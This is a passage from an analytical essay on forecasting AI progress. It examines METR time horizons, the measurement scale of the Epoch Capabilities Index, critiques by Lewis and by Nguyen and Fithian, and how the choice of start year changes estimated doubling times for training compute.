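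His most recent example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that roughly 20% of tasks are exposed to language models, that 23% of those are worth automating (a share taken from a study of computer vision), and that costs on them fall by about 15%. All three figures describe the AI of about that time, and the calculation includes no growth rate that could be wrong. If the estimate proves far too low, as Erdil expects, the main reason will be the tasks it left out. Nobody can check it before 2034, so for now it shows only that Erdil and Acemoglu disagree.

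### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with nearly eight months left, METR recorded 3 hours 6 minutes. The forecast will be too low if a later model raises that record by a tenth before the year ends. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 131 days, which is METR's figure for the 50% horizon since 2023, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of December.

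Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Growth from there to the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is too slow by a factor of 1.6 compared with METR's 131 days, whereas the typical participant in 1975 was off by a factor of five. Seven months is also the doubling time that Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 for the period since 2019. The panel's forecast thus looks more like an exponential with an out-of-date growth rate than a straight line, although a calculation from a single model with such a wide margin of error can't prove it.

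By contrast, *AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. The scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and accelerate it. When Kokotajlo and colleagues later graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had taken exponential growth seriously and had also allowed for doubling times to shorten. They graded themselves, but the result is more credible than most self-assessments because it counts against them.

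On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, the median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" also moved later between 2025 and July 2026. This shift is weaker evidence than a prediction that has been checked against the outcome, because the event hasn't happened and the later forecast could turn out to be less accurate. The people answering may also have changed. Still, if the forecasters were consistently underestimating AI, their median would have to keep moving earlier.

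*AI 2027* is enough to refute the idea that everyone who forecasts AI underestimates it. But three cases can't show how forecasters err on average. They concern different things (a test result, the pace of a scenario and a date), and they come from the same two years. If AI advances unexpectedly fast in one year, most forecasts for that year will be too conservative, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one. Writers also tend to remember examples that support their view. Those who accuse AI sceptics of exponential growth bias often cite energy agencies that kept expecting solar power to level off, while Piper's counterexample is a baby who would weigh 7.5 trillion pounds if its early growth continued.

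A proper test would separate forecasters' arithmetic from their beliefs about AI. Researchers could give AI forecasters a doubling time and a period, ask them for the resulting level, and ask separately how long they expect the doubling to last. Forecasters who got the first answer badly wrong would have the bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria described. Those who got it right but still forecast little progress would need to explain what they expect to slow AI down.

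## How the scale of measurement decides how far AI seems to have come

Even someone who reasons correctly about exponential growth has to choose which quantity to extrapolate. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen along a nearly straight line since September 2024, while METR's time horizons have risen ever more steeply. Progress looks steady on the ECI chart and explosive on the time-horizon chart, although the two cover many of the same models.

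The two charts conflict less than they seem to. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If E is a model's ECI and h its time horizon, then for any two models

h₂ / h₁ = 2^((E₂ − E₁)/5)

At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR's own figure for the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. The match is this close partly by luck, because the rule is rough and the two trends cover different periods.

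The choice of axis affects how far AI seems to have come. The table below runs from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to Claude Opus 4.6, and shows how much of that distance each model had covered.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Share of the distance, in minutes | Share of the distance, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 8% | 53% |
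| o3 | 121 minutes | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 29% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 44% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 100% | 100% |

More than half of the progress came with the last model when measured in minutes, but AI had already passed the halfway point with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when measured in doublings. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, which come from a table METR published in January 2026, because the value for Opus 4.6 includes a correction METR made on 3 March. The correction fixed a mistake in METR's statistical method and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is too small a change to remove the contrast between the columns.

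### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The type of scale determines which of these comparisons make sense. An ordinal scale shows only order, like finishing places in a race, where the winner may be a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, so a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is half as large as a rise from 100 °C to 120 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, at which there is none of the quantity, as with length, money or temperature in kelvins. Multiples make sense only on a ratio scale, so 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C.

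| Type of scale | Changes to the numbers that lose no information | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | "B is better than A" |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also "AI improved more this year than last year" |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also "B is ten times as good as A" and "growth is exponential" |

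ECI has no true zero. If the goal is an ECI of 200, GPT-5, at 150, seems to be three-quarters of the way there. But if Epoch AI shifted the whole scale down by 100, GPT-5 would be at 50 and the goal at 100, so the same model would be only halfway. On an interval scale like this, we can identify the model halfway between two others, as the table above does for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, but we can't tell what fraction of the progress from zero capability to the goal has been made.

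For the same reason, nobody can say whether ECI grows exponentially. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at each step, but adding 100 to each number gives 101, 102, 104, 108, which doesn't. If adding 100 to every score on a scale doesn't change what the scores mean, "growth by a constant factor" has no meaning on that scale. Time does have a true zero, so time horizons can grow exponentially, though whether capability is proportional to time horizon is a separate question.

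Epoch AI claims that ECI is linear, meaning that it is an interval scale of capability. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope should mean faster progress.

### Lewis's argument against every y-axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, denies that ECI or any other current measure is such a scale. His argument about ECI starts with the link function, the curve that turns the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a model scores 27% if it is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if it is level with it, and 88% if it is two units above it. The step from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the step from 27% to 50%. If Epoch AI had used a straight line, the ratio would be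 1.65.

Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues, who developed the index, also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). He considers this a minor problem for the broad trend, since any reasonable curve would show models improving at a similar overall pace. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank among all models gives a similar chart, and rank and ECI have a correlation of about 0.97.

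Rank is still an obviously bad measure of progress. If a company releases one greatly improved model, the top rank rises by one, but if it reaches the same ability through a hundred small upgrades, the top rank rises by a hundred. Lewis thinks ECI has a subtler version of this fault, because people write benchmarks to tell current and near-future models apart. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark distinguished between more and more similar models, scores on the new benchmarks would still climb from low to high, and the index might continue along its straight line.

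Epoch AI's statistical fit can separate these possibilities only by assuming that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. It's not obvious why this should be true of benchmarks as different as chess puzzles and science questions. Without the assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them, so ECI becomes an ordinal scale.

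Lewis reports that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which might exaggerate the acceleration that both ECI and time horizons show in that year. But he acknowledges that the fit may have accounted for this correctly, in which case the index would still be accurate. His argument shows that Epoch AI has not established that the index's intervals are equal, but it does not show that they are badly wrong.

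A reader replied to Lewis that ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units. There is a good mathematical reason for this view. In the logistic model, the odds of success on a question are

p / (1 − p) = e^(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the question and α is the slope. Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so steady growth in capability is exponential growth in the odds. Odds also have a true zero, which seems to provide the missing ratio scale.

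In ECI, though, α differs between benchmarks, so the same gain multiplies the odds by a different factor on each one. Lewis's deeper objection applies even if α is the same for every benchmark. Someone who answers six out of ten maths questions correctly has odds of 3 to 2, and someone who answers four has odds of 2 to 3. The first person's odds are 2.25 times as high, but that doesn't make them 2.25 times as good at maths. Odds measure skill at chess better, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning.

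### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Time horizons do have a zero point, but Lewis argues that reading them as amounts of capability has absurd consequences. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If minutes measure capability, Opus 4.6 added 399 minutes of it, more than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis uses 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, which makes the increase 426 minutes. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the same step is worth only about 6 ECI points, compared with 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

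This example depends on which tasks METR uses and how it fits the curve. Some of METR's tasks are public, and when METR used only the private ones, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%. On the private tasks, Opus 4.6 would have added only about half as much to the horizon as all earlier progress had. METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were at least as good on every task. Removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

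Lewis's general point doesn't depend on Opus. Anyone who takes minutes as a linear measure of capability has to believe that each new doubling brings as much progress as all of history before it, for as long as the trend lasts. METR warns against applying its time horizons to work in general, but if they were multiplied by a constant to allow for harder conditions, each doubling would still equal all earlier progress. Avoiding this requires a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one.

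Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and that a less able person needs a constant multiple of the time a more able one does. He guesses that a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics would take him weeks with the textbooks, far longer than it would take a doctoral student, yet we wouldn't usually call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human times behave like this, a steady rise in AI ability will look exponential when measured by the number of minutes tasks take people.

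METR's raw scores fit this account. Lewis shows that the share of tasks models complete has risen in roughly straight lines, and that the time horizon has doubled about once for every 6 percentage points gained. The spacing of the tasks can explain that number. They range from about a second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings, so if METR had spread them evenly across those doublings, each would contain 6% of the tasks. The same successes and failures produce a roughly straight line when plotted as the share of tasks completed and an exponential when plotted as the time horizon.

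Lewis grants that hours may be the natural unit, since employers pay for many kinds of work by the hour, and that test scores may therefore understate exponential progress. But anyone who measures AI this way should measure people the same way. By that measure, a child who goes from learning times tables to earning a doctorate improves by many orders of magnitude, and an AI could be a thousand times better than the average expert without being close to the best.

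### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

Taking logarithms gives every doubling of the time horizon the same weight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the doublings deserve it, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They began with a version of METR's method in which the log-odds that system j completes a task of human length t are

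log(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − β · log₂ t

Here α_j is the system's ability and β determines how quickly its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They required only that f never decrease and be the same for all 26 systems. The curve converts human time into difficulty for AI, and the data determine its shape.

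The relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A system therefore needs relatively little improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but much more to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold rises and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart.

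Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model also allows for related tasks sharing some of their difficulty and for repeated attempts having similar results. When a system tries the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. This happened in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

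They tested the new curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicting the results on the rest. Both of their models did better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch matters more for the history of AI progress than for estimates of the best recent systems.

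Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Both they and METR use release dates only to plot the results, so the pattern over time is an empirical finding. They found that the abilities α_j from their model, suitably rescaled, match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption spreads the gains evenly across the flat stretch, so its chart may be a better record of ability on its tasks than of time horizons in minutes. That supports using doublings to measure progress on these tasks, but not Epoch AI's stronger claim about capability in general.

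The result also makes long extrapolations less certain. METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans should stay straight beyond that. If it flattens again, AI systems could go from day-long to month-long tasks with little improvement. If it steepens, the same step could take much longer than the trend suggests.

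### Predicting which tasks can be delegated

Another reader answered Lewis that engineers seldom worry about whether a scale is the true one. They list the outcomes they care about and the quantities they can measure, then build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements and keep checking it. By this standard, a time horizon needs no deeper justification if a manager can use it to decide which tasks to give an AI.

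On METR's own tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts AI success overall, but only weakly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. But a 50% success rate is rarely enough to delegate a task. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Extending the logistic curve behind Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons to 98% would give a horizon of about one minute, though this is not a real estimate because the curve fits very easy tasks poorly. METR says that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Still, the same model can have a horizon of hours or minutes depending on the success rate required.

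Horizons also often don't carry over to other kinds of work. According to METR, they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with the AI's success rate. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work an AI can take over. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

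The evidence on productivity is similarly mixed. Lewis notes that while time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats about the later result. A manager would learn more from testing an AI on the work in question than from METR's chart.

Better predictions would not show which axis is right. If METR replaced each horizon with its logarithm and adjusted the forecasting formula to match, a manager could make the same forecast for every task. The same is true of any other rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. A scale can therefore be very useful for deciding what to delegate to AI without showing whether AI progress is steady or explosive.

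Choosing between the axes requires naming an outcome that has its own units, such as hours of work saved or money earned. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad for this reason. The amount customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the model is. A trend measured in clear units can still be unsafe to extend. One reader remarked that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

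## Training compute and the choice of a first year

Training compute avoids the dispute over axes because a count of operations has a true zero. Even so, researchers who fitted trends to it between 2018 and 2022 reported doubling times from 3.4 months to more than two years. They broadly agreed on how much compute individual systems had used, but they included different systems and started their trends in different years.

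### OpenAI's trend from 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, following the long-standing trend in computer chips known as Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, begins in 2012 with AlexNet, the image-recognition system that drew wide attention to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). It ends in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go.

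The chart includes the fifteen systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations in a network and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming they ran at about a third of their maximum speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). OpenAI thought its estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, which hardly matters in a 300,000-fold rise.

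The entry rule, which selected the systems that used the most compute, matters more. It excluded the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because that work needed only 0.089 petaflop/s-days. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives a figure of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, about 21,000 times as much. The rule is reasonable for studying the frontier, but it lets one project with unusually high compute use determine where the trend line ends.

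Comparing the largest systems in pairs, and ignoring everything in between, makes the effect easy to see. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report that shares its title with OpenAI's post, gives a training compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, a language model from May 2020. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

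| First and last system | Months between them | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 61 | 18.3 | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 31 | 1.0 | 32 months |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 62 | 10.6 | 5.8 months |
| AlexNet to Grok 4 | 154 | 29.9 | 5.2 months |

The first series is steep because it ends with AlphaGo Zero, and the second is almost flat because it starts there. AlphaGo Zero makes no difference over the thirteen years in the last row.

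### Three eras from 1952

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each had to involve learning, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product. Recent papers have had little time to gather citations, so Sevilla and colleagues chose systems from 2020 onwards by judgement. They also dropped a few systems that had used far less compute than others of their time.

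| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The large-scale systems are those that used an exceptional amount of compute for their time, beginning with the first AlphaGo in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by eye, then set a statistical threshold to match their selection. They say they are not confident in the distinction, but when they lowered the threshold to include 32 large systems instead of 20, the doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

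OpenAI largely agrees with the first row. In an addendum to its post, it extended its data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012. The estimates differ for the years after that. To find out why, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to their own data for OpenAI's period, from September 2012 to December 2017. With 31 systems instead of 15, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small sample was not the main cause of the difference.

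For December 2017 to February 2022, the fitted doubling time is 4.5 months. Yet a single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, which is slower than either period alone. This is possible because the two separate lines do not meet. The first ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. The training compute of notable systems presumably did not fall twentyfold that month. The points are widely scattered, so the slope of a line fitted to a few years of data can change a lot depending on the points near its ends.

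At a doubling every 5.7 months, compute would have doubled about 11 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The other seven doublings arise because AlphaGo Zero was much further above the general trend than AlexNet was. Sevilla and colleagues accept that one could instead read their data as a single trend that slowed after 2017. They prefer to treat the large systems as a separate series, partly because companies had begun to spend far more on them than one would have expected from earlier trends.

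### From 2018 to 2025

AlphaGo Zero was still the largest experiment when Carey wrote in July 2018. Grok 4 came out seven years later and was the largest model to date in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The table starts from AlphaGo Zero and shows the growth each doubling time would have produced over those 84 months.

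| Doubling time | Data behind it | Doublings | Growth | Largest run in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 24.7 | 27 million-fold | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 6 months | Sevilla and colleagues, 2010–2022, rounded | 14 | 16,000-fold | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale, 2015–2022 | 8.5 | 360-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 13.8 months | One line from 1952 to 2022 | 6.1 | 68-fold | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
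| 21.3 months | Sevilla and colleagues, 1952–2010 | 3.9 | 15-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 7.2 months | Grok 4, as estimated | 11.6 | 3,100-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

OpenAI's rate overshoots by a factor of nearly 9,000 and the six-month rate by about five. The large-scale rate falls short by a factor of nearly nine and the pre-2010 rate by about 200. Two analysts who started from the same present and had the same data on AlexNet and AlphaGo could therefore have made forecasts for 2025 that differed by more than a millionfold, depending on which years they fitted.

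The Grok 4 figure is rough because Epoch AI based it largely on what it calls vague public statements by xAI. The estimates for some other recent models are even rougher. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. But even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, much less than the 13 doublings by which OpenAI's trend was too high.

### The cost of the 2018 trend

Carey had shown within two months that the trend could not last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that a technology company would spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. At the growth rate OpenAI had measured, and allowing for cheaper chips, companies would reach that limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain the trend for five to six years by spending 1% of GDP, and a thousandfold fall in the price of compute would add another three or four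 years.

The start date also affects this estimate. With a six-month doubling time, the same calculation gives companies roughly six to nine years. Someone who measured the trend from 2012 would have thought it much nearer its end than someone who measured it from 2010 and treated the large systems separately, even though both assumed the same $20 billion limit.

Lohn and Musser used Google's rates for renting chips to estimate the cost of continuing the trend. A training run that kept to the trend would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at more than $450 million. By October 2024 one run would cost more than the peak annual spending on the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the whole US GDP. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027. They expected the trend to break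 by about 2024, if it had not already.

Lohn and Musser write that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" to GPT-3, but by their own figures growth had already slowed. GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which works out at a doubling every 4.8 months, and it was less than a fifth of the size their trend line predicted for its release date. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, close to what the trend line predicted for three and a half years earlier.

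The critics were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last. Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms and narrower applications than on larger training runs. But the largest runs kept growing, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. Lohn and Musser could infer little about the later growth rate from the end of the earlier one.

Another criticism was that fast growth in compute, even if it lasted, did not necessarily support OpenAI's call to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, accepted OpenAI's figures but pointed out that they could support a pessimistic forecast. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each doubling must have produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would also run out sooner. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since a doubling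 time for compute doesn't measure how much progress each doubling produces.

### Epoch AI's later estimates

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. Several choices of sample and start date gave these rates:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
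| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

The two AlphaGo systems still lower the growth rate after 2018 in this larger sample. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because they used most of their compute to generate data from simulated games, which is unusual in machine learning.

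Training compute for language models since 2017 has had nearly the same doubling time that OpenAI found for AI as a whole from 2012. Epoch AI thinks it grew so fast because language models started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds until around 2020. It suggests something similar happened in deep learning before 2018, when experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. In both cases, a series that starts when the field is young includes a period of catching up that the field can't repeat.

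Epoch AI also checked whether someone in 2020 could have predicted the training compute of later models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four to five times a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But that growth rate is based partly on data from after 2020. In the earlier data alone, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extending these rates to Grok 4 gives a range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is within that range, but the upper end is more than fifty times the lower.

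Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI analysis found growth of 4.2 times a year since 2018, and starting in 2017 or 2019 instead made little difference. Over seven years, growing 5 times a year rather than 4.2 more than triples the final amount of compute. Individual releases can depart from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

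### Choosing a start date after seeing the data

Measuring a trend from the point where growth seems to pick up tends to exaggerate the growth rate. Suppose that training compute doubles every six months, but individual systems fall up to a factor of ten above or below that trend line. An analyst who starts where the chart turns upwards will tend to start with a system below the line. If that system is a factor of ten below and the series ends five years later with one a factor of ten above, the series contains 16.6 doublings instead of 10, and the doubling time appears to be 3.6 months. Over twenty years, the same two deviations would shorten the doubling time only to 5.1 months.

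AlexNet doesn't fit this pattern, because it used about six times as much compute as the trend line fitted by Sevilla and colleagues gives for September 2012. Starting there made growth look slower, so OpenAI's steep slope came from the later end of the series. Hindsight may still have influenced the choice of year, because the boom that followed AlexNet made it a landmark.

Those who start in the 2010s can reply that the cause of the growth had changed by then, and that an average over two different processes describes neither. The line from 1952 to 2022 supports this, since it is too steep for the years before 2010 and underestimates Grok 4's training compute by a factor of nearly fifty. But they need evidence of that change other than the bend in the curve.

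Deep learning was under way before AlexNet won its competition in 2012. Researchers were training neural networks on graphics chips by 2006 and had built networks about as deep as AlexNet by 2010. Leading speech-recognition laboratories had also turned to deep learning before AlexNet's win. Sevilla and colleagues therefore date the era from 2010. The exact year hardly affects their estimate of the doubling time for training compute, which is 5.6 months starting from 2010 and 5.7 months starting from 2012.

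The case for starting a new trend in 2015 is weaker, although companies did begin to pay for much larger experiments, which should matter most to anyone interested in the frontier. Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 of these large systems and identified them by compute, the same quantity whose trend they wanted to measure. Epoch AI later replaced that definition with the ten largest models at any time, which raised its estimate of frontier growth since 2010 from 3.7-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

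Epoch AI used a computer search to find the breakpoint instead of choosing it by eye. For the ten largest models, a line that bends around 2018 fitted better than a straight one in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. Epoch AI penalised the bent line for its extra parameters, but searching many possible dates still gives it some advantage. For all notable models, neither a bent line nor a hyperbola was reliably better than a plain exponential.

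Starting in the 1950s leaves the least room for choosing a convenient year, and it shows how steady the early growth was. OpenAI found that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on the compute that researchers used. However, the early record includes only 19 systems in 58 years, and OpenAI trusts its estimates for them only to within a factor of ten.

Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster hardware (1.4-fold a year), more chips (1.7-fold) and longer training runs (1.5-fold). Hardware speed alone doubles about every two years, roughly the rate at which training compute grew before 2010. If companies stopped adding chips and lengthening training runs, compute would again grow at about that rate, so the pre-2010 data are still relevant to what would happen after spending levels off.

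## Capability trends counted from 2019, 2023 or 2024

The doubling time of measured capability also depends on the year the trend starts. In January 2026, METR fitted exponentials to the 50% time horizons of the leading models, starting from 2019, 2023 and 2024. It ran these fits for both its previous set of 170 tasks and a new set of 228.

| Start of the fit window | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth at the new rate |
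|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

If progress sped up in 2024, a trend line fitted from 2019 understates the recent pace because it averages in the slower years. Starting the line in 2024 avoids this but leaves less data to fit. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, but none for either of its estimates since 2024. Only 11 models on the new list held the record when they came out, and some of those came out before 2024.

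### Old models and new tasks

The 2019 figure for the new tasks combines later models' horizons on those tasks with the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the old tasks. METR did not rerun these three models on the new tasks, partly because that would have required significant changes to the software that lets them use tools. The doubling time came out the same, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the oldest models have the most influence on the slope of the line and their values are identical in both fits.

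*Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning, and repeats the fit with one model left out each time. Leaving out GPT-3.5, an early model, substantially lengthened the doubling time, although the error bars became wide enough to include the original estimate.

For the window from 2023, METR could use new measurements throughout, and its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. The models were almost the same, but METR had added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53. On the new set of tasks, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old set and 6.5 times on the new one. METR also switched testing software, but found that this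 made little difference. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the 131-day estimate depends partly on the choice of tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a later analysis of its method, METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the longest estimated times are probably too high, which raises the horizons of the strongest models most. One statistical correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

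As with training compute, an error like this matters more in a short window. Suppose Opus 4.5's horizon was really 224 minutes, not 320. The doubling time counted from GPT-4 would rise from 151 to 164 days. The doubling time counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months before Opus 4.5, would rise from 113 to 144 days.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through METR's whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, METR has underestimated how long those tasks would take a typical person,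 and the true trend is steeper than the published one.

### Five doublings to a month of work

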